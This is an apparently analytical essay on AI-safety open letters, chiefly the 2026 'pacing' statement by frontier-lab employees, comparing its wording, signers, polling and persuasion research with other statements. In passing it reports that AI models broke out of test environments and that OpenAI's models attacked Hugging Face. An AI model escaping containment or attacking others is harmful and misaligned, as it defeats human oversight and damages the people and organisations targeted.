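The pacing statement avoids many of these disputes because it does not call on anyone to stop building anything. It is also carefully worded. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* includes Mowshowitz's own reading and detailed criticism by Nate Soares, who had argued a year earlier that mild proposals make grave warnings less believable.

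*Pacing the Frontier* begins with the hope that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", adding that this "is not guaranteed". Few people who work at an AI company would disagree. Soares complained that engineers arguing over whether a bridge would collapse would not start by saying it could make commuting dramatically better. Mowshowitz also thought the opening sentence played down the danger more than any other.

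The next sentences make the statement's boldest claim, that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" that AI capabilities will then advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Soares called this passage "solid". Someone who thinks AI progress is about to stall could not honestly sign it. But the passage does not describe what might happen if people lost control, so a signer need not believe that anyone would die.

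The statement continues that society "may need the option to buy time" so that people can deal with "emerging risks", improve security and oversee AI more closely. The words "may" and "option" soften this clause, since signers need not agree that society will have to buy time. Soares thought the public would take "emerging risks" to mean recent incidents in which AI models had broken out of test environments, while some signers would be thinking of machines that replaced humanity. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could do much against an AI that was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and approved of it. He took the clause to mean that security and oversight were necessary, not that they would be enough.

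The statement then says that companies don't slow down by themselves because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" and the world lacks the tools to slow the whole field together. It attributes the problem to competition rather than to any one company's managers, so an employee could sign without accusing their employer of recklessness.

The request follows a short phrase about "building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". Soares took this as an attempt to pretend that somebody had the problem under control. Mowshowitz took it as a pitch to the White House, which would find it easier to extend an existing policy than to start a new one.

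The request is for the US government to "support an international effort" to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It specifies who should act and roughly what they should produce. But it would be hard to tell whether the government had complied, since a small research grant and a treaty with China could both count as support. Tim Fist, a policy researcher, pointed out that the statement did not describe the intended interventions or offer evidence that would persuade lawmakers. He suggested starting with the government's ability to monitor AI development and with better enforcement of chip export controls. Mowshowitz thought both were good ideas but that putting such details in the statement would have been a serious mistake.

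#### "Pace" instead of "pause"

The word "pace" allowed people who wanted very different speeds of AI development to sign. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz's follow-up in August, Daniel Eth compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car unless the driver could turn it off. Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI and had signed the statement, said that he and most of the signers he knew had a temporary slowdown in mind, and that AI would still advance much faster during it than it does today.

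Some other signers wanted much more. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". His colleague Leo Gao wrote that people had to slow the race in order to survive. But Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. For Grace Atwood of Anthropic, slowing down meant moving more research into safety, not doing less of it.

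If the statement had used "pause", Ball and McCoy would probably have refused to sign, while Carroll and Gao might well have signed anyway. Avoiding the word made the statement less clear. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed but commented in akrolsmir's copy that people would need "much more clarity" about what the ability to pace development meant. The careful wording also did not prevent misunderstanding. In an August letter urging companies to stop, Senator Bernie Sanders described the mechanism the signers wanted as "a pause button".

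### The value of an option

Someone who opposes slowing AI development now can still want the ability to do it later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slowdown does 10 units of harm but prevents 100 units if AI progress turns out to be dangerously fast. For a person who puts the chance of that danger at *p*, slowing down now has an expected net benefit of 100*p* − 10 units, which is positive only if *p* is above 10 per cent.

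Suppose that building the tools costs 1 unit and lets governments wait to see whether the danger appears, so that they pay for a slowdown only if it does. The average gain is then 90*p* − 1, which is positive if *p* is above about 1.1 per cent. Anyone who puts *p* between 1.1 and 10 per cent would reject an immediate slowdown but still have a reason to sign a request for tools.

Several signers reasoned this way. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous but called having the option to slow down "a no-brainer". Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, described deliberate pacing as "heavy-handed and potentially extreme" and said the world might never need it. But she wrote that if it did, nobody could safely invent it in the middle of a crisis.

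The calculation changes if governments might misuse the tools. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that they do, which would do 50 units of harm. The average gain falls by 5 units, and a person now needs to put the chance of danger above 6.7 per cent. According to Mowshowitz, some opponents of the pacing statement saw international tyranny in any groundwork for cooperation. They might accept the chance of danger and still refuse to sign because they put the chance of misuse much higher than 10 per cent.

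Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, an AI company, also feared concentrated power, but he signed for that reason. He wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would put AI in a few people's hands, and that a mechanism invented in a crisis was sure to be bad. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, thought that pacing could do more harm than good, but he preferred a carefully planned attempt to a sudden one. Both assumed that governments would try to slow AI in an emergency even if unprepared. If that is right, preparation reduces the risk of misuse, but if governments would otherwise do nothing, having the tools might tempt them to act.

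The illustration also depends on people recognising the danger in time. Song wanted "broad international consensus" before anyone used the tools, a standard almost as demanding as the scientific consensus in the superintelligence statement. Gao thought the race was already deadly. The two could agree to build the same tools but disagree, when a decision was urgent, about whether to use them.

Preparation may also be impossible without rivals' cooperation. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, the Google engineer O'Callahan (2026) responded to people who thought that China or reckless companies made the effort hopeless. He argued that controlling AI was as much in the Chinese Communist Party's interest as in everyone else's, and that each side would need ways to check what the other was doing. He added that Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download, so outsiders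 would notice if the releases stopped. That would reveal a change in strategy, but not what a company was training in secret.

### The signers and their share of company staff

The number of signatures rose from 1,134 in akrolsmir's copy to 1,171 in a later copy of the official page, and Mowshowitz gave the total as 1,224 the day after publication. In akrolsmir's copy, 533 signers worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. Mowshowitz thought xAI, Elon Musk's company, was the only conspicuous absence.

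OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI said that AI progress might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its research on self-improving AI systems pointed to the same need. These endorsements removed much of the risk for employees who signed afterwards. They also suggest that the statement required little of the companies, which could support it while training their next models.

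A reader of Mowshowitz's post raised a related doubt about whether the letter would work, arguing that open letters from employees succeed when they put pressure on management, as OpenAI's staff did when they demanded Sam Altman's return, and that this letter was trying to change government policy instead. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed but said he would also like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. A request addressed to the companies might have been easier to fulfil, but their executives would have had to decide whether to promise something.

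Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July, using employee counts from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Employees according to LinkedIn | Signers counted by Trask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

LinkedIn is a poor source for these totals because people choose which employer to list, may not update their profiles after leaving, and may not have a profile at all. If LinkedIn's figure for Anthropic was 20 per cent too high, for example, the company's true share was nearly 12 per cent. But Anthropic would need about 16,300 employees, almost three times LinkedIn's figure, for its share to be as low as OpenAI's, so the difference between the two companies is probably real.

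Trask counted signers by searching the page for each company's name, which can count a person twice. One Google employee's entry, for instance, contains "Google" in both the job title and the employer's name. Double counting matters little here, since akrolsmir's slightly lower counts from the same day give shares of 9.6, 3.2 and 1.9 per cent.

The figure for Google DeepMind has a more serious problem, because Trask appears to have divided signers from all of Google by the staff of DeepMind alone, which makes DeepMind's share look too high. The list gives most of these signers' employer as Google, and at least one works for Google Cloud. But the LinkedIn staff count is much too small for all of Google and presumably covers only DeepMind.

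Even accurate shares would not measure how many employees agreed with the statement, because the estimates date from the day it appeared, when many may not have seen it or had time to decide. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, since far more than 4 per cent of the most prominent people had signed. The company totals also include sales and recruiting staff, so the shares can't show how common support was among researchers.

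### How much more the statement could have said

Mowshowitz and Soares both welcomed the pacing statement but thought it understated the danger. They disagreed about whether that understatement was acceptable. Mowshowitz placed the statement on the Pareto frontier between explicitness and support, meaning that it could not have been more explicit without losing signers. Soares thought it "decent by the standards of 2024" but "a far cry from real candor".

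Soares was fairly satisfied with the request itself, apart from the word "pace". Most of his complaints were about how the statement described the danger. He proposed replacing the clause about buying time with one saying that society may need the option to stop "before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He argued that the word "may" already kept signers from claiming too much. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with this version but believed that many people would not have signed a statement that said "stop", so he supported leaving the word out.

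Ball's remark about a slowdown that would still be faster than today's progress supports Mowshowitz's argument. McCoy also cared that the letter did not call for stopping. But neither comment shows that every soft phrase was necessary. Mowshowitz himself would have changed "AI's potential" to "potential upside", and it is hard to imagine many people refusing to sign over that change. To know whether the letter was on the frontier, we would need to know how potential signers reacted to other drafts.

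Drake Thomas of Anthropic signed the statement even though its mild wording did not satisfy him. He put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 per cent, a figure he stressed was very approximate. He would have preferred the statement to talk about avoiding catastrophe before realising AI's potential. His own list of things to do with the extra time was much more specific, and included better methods for understanding how AI models work and outside audits of the companies. He still thought the statement was probably close to the best possible for that level of agreement.

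A government official who read only the statement would not learn that one signer thought extinction or something equally bad was almost as likely as not. The organisers published signers' comments on the same page, and some contained much graver warnings than the statement. This answers part of Soares's criticism, because signers could agree on a modest request and still state their fears in their own words. But only 70 of the 1,134 people in akrolsmir's copy had left a comment, and anyone quoting the statement could leave the comments out.

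### Ball's two decisions

Ball publicly opposed the superintelligence statement in 2025 and signed the pacing statement nine months later. He explained both decisions, so readers can compare how one person responded to two different asks, which is rarely possible.

| Feature | Superintelligence statement (opposed) | Pacing statement (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Hope about AI's benefits | In the context paragraph | In the opening sentence |
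| Extinction | In the context paragraph | Not mentioned |
| Important term without a precise meaning | "Superintelligence" | "Pace" |
| International cooperation | Not mentioned, but probably needed | Requested |
| Action | A prohibition | Development of tools |
| Conditions for ending it | Two | None |

Hope about AI probably didn't determine Ball's choice, since both statements express it. It does fit his views, as he wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that technology's effect on people had been "overwhelmingly good". Vagueness can't be the whole explanation either. In the debate, Ball called the idea of banning superintelligence "nebulous", yet he signed a request to "pace" AI without knowing what tools it would involve. He had also doubted that countries would cooperate, but the pacing statement explicitly asks for an international effort.

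Not mentioning extinction may have helped. Ball told Shapira that he put the chance of AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01 per cent. But the superintelligence statement mentions extinction only in its context paragraph, as one of several concerns, and Ball's criticism focused on the ban.

The clearest difference is between deciding to restrict AI and preparing to do so. When Ball signed the pacing statement, he said he did not know "whether or when" the world would need to slow AI development, but he thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for doing so. A request for a plan doesn't require anyone to define superintelligence in law, choose who may research it or decide when to lift a ban, which were the parts of the 2025 proposal that Ball disliked most.

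Ball had hinted at this in the debate, long before anyone asked him to sign the pacing statement. He told Tegmark that, depending on the details, he would have been open to a statement saying "we need to investigate", or to one about the guarantees AI laboratories should be able to give. He said he would not have had the same "visceral negative reaction" to these. These remarks are better evidence than his 2026 explanation because he had no signature to justify when he made them.

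But Ball's circumstances had changed too. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that he was joining the company to lead a new team working on its advanced AI policy and internal governance. A month later he signed a statement that OpenAI's chief scientist also signed and the company endorsed. His new job gave him a reason to support it and probably gave him access to information he had lacked. The statement also appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Nolan reported that the incident had alarmed people inside and outside the labs.

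Ball's beliefs may also have changed. In the debate he compared AI that improves AI to using iron to make better iron, and said that such loops had never produced a runaway process. The pacing statement says there is a real risk of one. In an interview with Robert Wiblin before he joined OpenAI, Ball said that democratic government was "sort of meant to be reactive", which fits poorly with asking it to build tools for a problem that may never arise. He may have always thought the risk was small but worth preparing for, or he may have come to take it more seriously. Asking him whether he would sign the 2025 statement today would help separate the effect of its wording from that of a new job and nine more months of AI progress.

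## Whether smaller asks have drawn broader support

Dean Ball opposed a prohibition and later signed a request for tools. This fits the idea that smaller asks draw broader support, but he is only one person. If the idea is right, the statements since 2023 with the smallest asks should have the most varied signers.

### Five more statements

In September 2025, more than 200 people called for international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, meaning limits that no developer should cross. They included ten Nobel Prize winners, two former heads of state and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

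*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) asks for much more. The first of its five parts makes seven demands, including off-switches for powerful AI systems, independent review before companies develop some of them, and the 2025 statement's prohibition on superintelligence. According to AI Productivity, a technology website, the Future of Life Institute coordinated the declaration and the drafters met in person several times, ending with a ratification meeting in New Orleans in January 2026.

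"We Must Act Now", an 88-word statement by economists and AI researchers, warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Its organisers, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026), want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the effects and start building institutions to manage them. The statement sets no deadline and doesn't ask anyone to stop anything.

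Team Human, a campaign fronted by YouTube creators, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Its founders are Mario Joos, Oliver Gilpin and Drew Spartz, according to Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026). The Center for AI Safety supports the campaign and plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers. The creators' channels have more than 300 million subscriptions between them, but Diario TI points out that this is not a count of individual people or signatures.

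The last of the five texts, the "MisAnthropic" statement, accuses a single company, Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety published it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power". The National counted at least 80 signers.

| Statement | Ask | Signers at launch | Latest count | Who could sign | Groups present or absent |
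|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models above GPT-4 for at least six months | About 1,100 displayed | 31,810 | Anyone | Academics and technology figures; not Altman |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk a global priority | More than 350 | No running total | Experts and public figures | Heads of three leading laboratories; not Meta's leaders |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | Agree international limits by the end of 2026 | More than 200 | Unconfirmed | Mainly prominent people | Nobel laureates, former heads of state, senior laboratory staff |
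| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met | 800 to 1,000 | 134,015 (June 2026) | Anyone | Left and right, celebrities, religious leaders; no head of a leading laboratory confirmed |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Many rules, including the same prohibition | Over 200 organisations, by one account | Unconfirmed | Organisations and the public | Unions, religious groups, conservatives and progressives; no leading AI company confirmed |
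| We Must Act Now, July 2026 | Study and prepare for AI's economic effects | More than 200 | Nearly 2,000 (July 2026) | Mainly experts | Economists of left and right, AI company staff |
| Pacing statement, July 2026 | Develop tools for slowing AI | 1,134 | 1,386 (October 2026) | AI company employees | Anthropic's head and several chief scientists; not Altman |
| Team Human, October 2026 | Slow AI worldwide by agreement | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Anyone | More than 60 online creators |
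| MisAnthropic, November 2026 | Reject Anthropic's claim to be safe | At least 80 | Unconfirmed | Mainly prominent people | People who want faster AI progress and people who want slower |

### Totals and who could sign

The statements with the most signatures made large demands. The superintelligence statement has more than four times as many signatures as the pause letter, which has about 16 times as many as "We Must Act Now". If signature totals measured willingness to sign, these figures would suggest that larger asks draw more support.

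But both leading statements were open to the public, while the milder ones were meant mainly for experts or employees of particular companies. Even if every eligible person had signed the pacing statement, it could still have had far fewer signatures than the superintelligence statement.

A letter from February 2024 offers a slightly better comparison. The Future of Life Institute's index of its campaigns lists this appeal to world leaders, written with The Elders, a group of former statesmen and other public figures. It urged leaders to address climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. Although milder than the institute's superintelligence statement, it had only 2,672 signatures when the statement had 134,015. But AI was only one of its four subjects, and it attracted much less attention, so the size of its ask may have had little to do with the result.

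Launch figures suffer less from this problem because the organisers had usually recruited those signers beforehand. On 22 October 2025, The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) counted more than 800 people on the superintelligence statement, and Fortune (2025) counted more than 1,000. The pause letter had about as many. Among the milder texts, the extinction statement had about 350 signers, "We Must Act Now" had just over 200, and the pacing statement had 1,134 (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). These figures show no clear relationship between the size of an ask and the number of initial signers.

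The lists also grew at different rates. The pacing statement grew 22 per cent in the ten weeks after its launch, while the superintelligence statement grew more than a hundredfold in about eight months. "We Must Act Now" grew almost tenfold in two days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), so a mild statement can also spread quickly.

### Which company leaders signed

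The size of the ask better predicts whether company leaders will sign. The table covers eight prominent people and the five statements for which their decisions are easiest to establish. A dash means no signature is confirmed, not necessarily that the person refused to sign.

| Person | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement | We Must Act Now | Pacing statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
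| Geoffrey Hinton | – | Signed | Signed | – | Not eligible |
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not eligible |
| Sam Altman | Did not sign | Signed | – | – | Did not sign |
| Dario Amodei | – | Signed | – | – | Signed |
| Demis Hassabis | – | Signed | – | – | – |
| Elon Musk | Signed | – | – | – | – |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Declined | Signed | – | – | Not eligible |
| Yann LeCun | – | Not at launch | – | Signed | – |

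The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, but none is confirmed to have signed a text calling on companies to stop. AISafety.info's *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that some leading researchers have called for bans on technologies such as superintelligence and that the AI companies disagree.

Pranksters put Bill Gates's name on the pause letter, as they did Altman's, and the Center for AI Safety lists him as a signer of the extinction statement. The forgeries don't show whether either man would have signed the letter if asked, but both signed the statement, which made no demand of any company.

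Musk is a complicated exception. According to AISafety.info, he had just founded xAI when the letter came out but had not announced it. The pause he demanded could therefore have applied to his own company. But it could also have given that company time to catch up with OpenAI, so his signature is weak evidence that a pause would have harmed his interests much.

Altman's absence from the pacing statement, which OpenAI endorsed, is harder to explain by the size of the ask. He said in a podcast interview the day the statement appeared that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as quoted in The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. He wanted to do this without it looking like collusion between laboratories or like companies writing regulations for their own benefit. He did not present these views as a reason for not signing.

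Hassabis may have held a similar position. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, named him in her comment on *Pacing the Frontier* as one of the AI leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down, although his signature is not confirmed. By October, Team Human's *#TeamHuman* was claiming that the heads of all four leading AI companies had called for a slowdown. Chief executives can choose their own wording and conditions when they support a policy in a speech or an essay, but have to accept someone else's when they sign an open letter.

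Employees below the top level have been willing to go somewhat further. Senior staff from three leading laboratories signed the red lines call, even though it set governments a deadline. Transformer's description of the signers includes no head of those laboratories. This fits the idea that a demand is harder to sign for someone who would have to carry it out, but the organisers may just have found senior staff easier to reach.

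#### Sceptics who signed a warning about jobs

The heads of three laboratories signed the extinction statement, but LeCun, who has long doubted that AI threatens human survival, did not. Three years later he and Bengio both signed "We Must Act Now", according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the*.

Tyler Cowen made a similar choice. He had complained that the extinction statement contained no recommendations, yet Axios lists him among the signers of "We Must Act Now", which offers hardly anything more specific than "incentives, guardrails, and institutions". Cowen is an economist, and the statement concerns his own field. He may have accepted its vagueness because he agreed with its diagnosis or trusted the other economists on the list.

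Silicon Canals reports that Dean Ball signed it too. He therefore objected to the prohibition but not to every statement about AI risk. Two weeks later, he also signed the pacing statement.

"We Must Act Now" demanded little action, like the extinction statement, but unlike that statement it didn't require signers to believe that AI might kill everyone. This may be why both LeCun and Bengio could sign it. According to the Daily Herald, Bengio based his case for signing on the trajectory of AI development, so he and LeCun may still have had quite different futures in mind.

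### Support across politics

Among politicians and the public, the largest demands have drawn strong support. Signers of the superintelligence statement included former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, former Joint Chiefs chairman Mike Mullen, Prince Harry, and the musician will.i.am. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, also signed, writing that AI would not achieve its promise unless people accounted for the risks.

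In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The center had organised the extinction statement, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of another organisation's text. But it is part of the same movement and used no formal measure of breadth. Its claim is most convincing for signatories from politics and public life, while the extinction statement had a better selection of company leaders.

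Signers of the call for a prohibition did not have to agree on much else. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted that some of Trump's most ardent supporters, including Bannon, had become uneasy about AI even as Trump embraced it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Nate Soares would have written a different statement but signed to avoid quarrelling over small differences. People can support a specific demand for different reasons, as they did with the extinction statement.

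Three creators who signed Team Human's call for a global slowdown also had different reasons for doing so. On the campaign's website, the creator of Joseph's Machines says he signed after AI models attacked a real company in July 2026. Lindsay Nikole signed partly to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos to fight misinformation. A statement can therefore unite people with different worries without being minimal.

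#### A long list of demands

The Pro-Human AI Declaration counts against the view that every added proposal drives people away. Its supporters include the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the largest American union federation), the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and Progressive Democrats of America. AI Productivity also lists the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader among the individual signers.

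Political scientists use the term *logrolling* for deals in which each side supports something the other wants. A long declaration can work similarly, with extra demands bringing in more people than they drive away. Unions may sign because of a clause about work and religious groups because of one about families, and both may accept a ban on superintelligence that neither would have proposed.

The way the declaration was written may have mattered as much as its content. Its supporters met repeatedly before publication, and in the experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues, having a say in the terms increased participation. This is one case, and nobody knows how many organisations took part in the meetings and then refused to sign. The coalition was politically broad, but the 42 organisations whose logos the declaration displays include none of the leading companies in the AI industry, which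 the coalition wanted to restrain.

People may also be agreeing to different things on different sign-up pages. Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), a campaign page for the declaration, reproduces its demands but invites people to sign if they agree that AI should adapt to humanity. The pledge beside the form mentions dignity, work and holding companies accountable, but not the ban on superintelligence. Someone who read only the pledge would be agreeing to a much smaller ask than someone who read the whole declaration.

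#### Few signers with opposing views

Signers of the MisAnthropic statement only had to agree that Anthropic didn't deserve its reputation. There were few of them, but some disagree profoundly about AI. Guillaume Verdon, whom Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) describes as a leading voice for accelerating AI development, signed alongside Max Tegmark, who led the campaign for a pause. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that both supporters and opponents of faster progress backed the statement.

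*AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile commentary in The Dossier, noted that Soares and Dan Hendrycks signed too. Hendrycks, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin had signed the 2023 extinction statement, as had Amodei. Agreeing that extinction was a serious risk did not commit them to a shared view of the companies that might cause it.

The accusation required little action from its signers, but anyone who worked for Anthropic or hoped to work with it had a strong reason not to sign. A harsh sentence about one company can put off people who would sign a demand for strict rules covering every company.

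### Public opinion

Surveys avoid some of the problems with signature lists because pollsters choose whom to ask and record those who disagree. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) reports separate polls on the pause and the extinction statement. The think tank recruited American adults online for both and adjusted the results to match the population.

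In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 people about a pause on certain kinds of AI research. It told them that "some" technology leaders had signed an open letter, and it briefly described the opposing view of others. An estimated 51 per cent of American adults supported a pause, 25 per cent opposed it, 20 per cent were neutral and 4 per cent did not know.

In early June, Rethink Priorities showed 2,407 people the extinction statement. An estimated 58 per cent supported it and 22 per cent opposed it. When asked whether they agreed with it, 59 per cent agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. The support and opposition figures are the better comparison with the pause, since the pause figures also measure support and opposition.

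The smaller ask was ahead by seven percentage points, which is too much for sampling error alone to explain, but the two questions also differed in wording. In three versions of an earlier YouGov question, support for a pause was 58 to 61 per cent, as high as support for the extinction statement. It was 60 per cent in the version that included an opposing argument. Another version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, and Rethink Priorities thought its own more neutral wording might explain its lower figure.

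AI Impacts, a research project that compiled polls from 2023, lists two more results that illustrate the problem. In a poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, 49 per cent supported a "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research and 25 per cent opposed it. When YouGov asked about a six-month pause, 80 per cent supported it, combining "strongly" and "somewhat", and 19 per cent opposed it. Almost no one in the YouGov poll was counted as undecided, which may have raised support. The 31-point difference between these two polls about a pause is much larger than the seven-point gap between the pause and the extinction statement.

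| Policy or statement | Poll | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on some AI research | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 51% | 25% |
| Pause on some AI research | YouGov, three wordings, 2023 | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Legally enforced pause | AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 2023 | 49% | 25% |
| Extinction statement | Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 58% | 22% |

Many Americans who supported a pause must have had reasons other than fear of extinction. In the April survey, only 9 per cent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22 per cent thought so within 50 years. These supporters might accept a pause because they worry about jobs or misinformation, yet reject a statement about extinction.

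Rethink Priorities later examined why some people disagreed with the extinction statement. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reported that 23.4 per cent of them rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, although some of these people saw other dangers. Many argued that other threats were more imminent. Like LeCun, those who disagreed often objected to the claim or its urgency, which a milder request for action would not have addressed.

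Rethink Priorities found no clear political differences in support for a pause, the larger ask, whereas Democrats were more likely than others to want a federal regulator for AI. It suggested that some respondents might have imagined companies pausing voluntarily. A large demand on companies can therefore still appeal to people who dislike government intervention.

#### Polls on a ban and on the 2026 proposals

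The Future of Life Institute's own poll, released with the superintelligence statement in 2025, found 64 per cent support for holding back superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter said the poll showed that about two in three American adults believed nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it was proven safe and controllable. This summary is close to the statement's scientific condition but omits its second condition, strong public support.

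Polls in 2026 have found even higher support. Team Human cites a September survey by Data for Progress in which 68 per cent backed a pause on advanced AI together with a ban on superintelligence. That package is a much larger ask than the extinction statement, yet it had ten points more support than the statement did in 2023. The comparison can't separate the effect of the size of the ask from the effect of three years of news about AI.

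In the organisers' poll for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, voters could choose between two general approaches. The first was to keep humans in charge, protect children and hold companies accountable. The second was to favour fast progress, light regulation and letting markets decide what worked. Voters preferred the first by 80 per cent to 10, with support from 89 per cent of Kamala Harris voters and 73 per cent of Trump voters.

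The poll is good evidence that the declaration's values appeal to both parties, but it does not measure support for each demand. Someone could prefer accountable companies to light regulation and still oppose banning superintelligence. The poll also put several attractive promises on one side, so a voter who cared only about protecting children had a clear reason to choose that side.

Survey respondents risk nothing by answering, since their names aren't published. Polls are therefore a better test of what the public finds acceptable than of what a chief executive would sign. Rethink Priorities also warned that people who agreed with the extinction statement might not support particular policies for making AI a priority.

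### Other explanations for the differences

The statements differed in more than what they asked for. The Future of Life Institute ran the two campaigns with the largest confirmed totals, the pause letter and then the superintelligence statement. It may have learned from the first how to promote the second, and it could invite earlier signers to sign again. Part of the superintelligence statement's success may therefore be due to the earlier campaign rather than to its own demand.

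The institute's two campaigns used similar methods, so comparing them removes some of these differences, but it is unclear which asked for more. The pause letter would have stopped work immediately, though perhaps for only six months, while the superintelligence statement could permanently prohibit something no company had yet built. The statement's higher total is evidence that smaller asks draw more support if the size of an ask depends mainly on how soon it takes effect, but evidence against this if size depends mainly on how long the ask lasts.

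Celebrity signers probably helped too. Prince Harry or an actor such as Joseph Gordon-Levitt can draw attention to a statement from people who never read about AI. Fortune named both men, along with Richard Branson and Steve Wozniak, in its report on the launch.

The Team Human campaign recruited the most energetically. The Center for AI Safety reported that creators published videos asking their followers to sign. One of them, Mark Rober, has more than 83 million subscribers. According to Diario TI, the campaign says that creators were not paid to join, but acknowledges that the center separately sponsored some videos about AI safety. A large final number of signatures would show that the campaign had reached many people willing to sign, but not that they preferred a slowdown to a milder request.

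Verification affects what the signature totals mean. The Future of Life Institute labels signatories of its open letters "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have announced their support publicly. Its routine checks on the other names are reasonable for a large petition, but they establish less about each person than direct contact does.

#### Changes in AI between statements

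The extinction survey came about six weeks after the pause survey, and the public might have grown more worried in between. Rethink Priorities asked about worry in both surveys. In April, 71 per cent worried no more than a little about AI in their daily lives, compared with 68 per cent in June. The change was small, so it probably explains little of the extinction statement's lead.

AI changed much more from 2023 to 2026. The pacing statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the growing interest in a slowdown to a summer of unsettling advances in AI capabilities. An employee who signed in July 2026 might have refused the same text a year earlier.

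These events also make it hard to compare laboratory leaders across the years. Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023 and the pacing statement in 2026. He may always have been willing to support preparations for a slowdown, or he may have only decided they were necessary after AI began doing much of the work of AI researchers.

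## Whether signatures have led to action

Signing an open letter might lead people to do more for its cause, and companies or governments might act because of who signed. Researchers have tested both effects in experiments, though not with statements about AI. The record of AI statements since 2023 is harder to interpret, because AI was changing quickly and a company that slowed down after a statement may have had other reasons.

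### From a small request to a larger one

In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. They telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked some of them a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house listing all its household products. Of the women who had answered the soap questions, 53 per cent agreed, compared with 22 per cent of those who had not been called before. Of those who had agreed to answer questions but were never asked them, 33 per cent agreed to the visit, too small an increase over 22 per cent to rule out chance.

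In their second experiment, Freedman and Fraser went door to door asking people to sign a petition or display a small sign, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later a different person, from a different organisation, asked the same people to put a very large "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn.

| First request | Share who agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|
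| Small sign about safe driving | 76.0% |
| Petition about safe driving | 47.8% |
| Small sign about keeping California beautiful | 47.6% |
| Petition about keeping California beautiful | 47.4% |
| None | 16.7% |

A petition almost tripled the share who agreed, even when the petition was unrelated to driving. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who had said yes once began to see themselves as people who support good causes.

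Later experiments found weaker effects. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman, Cole and colleagues, 1983) combined the available studies and found a small average effect. Nearly half the studies showed no effect or one in the opposite direction.

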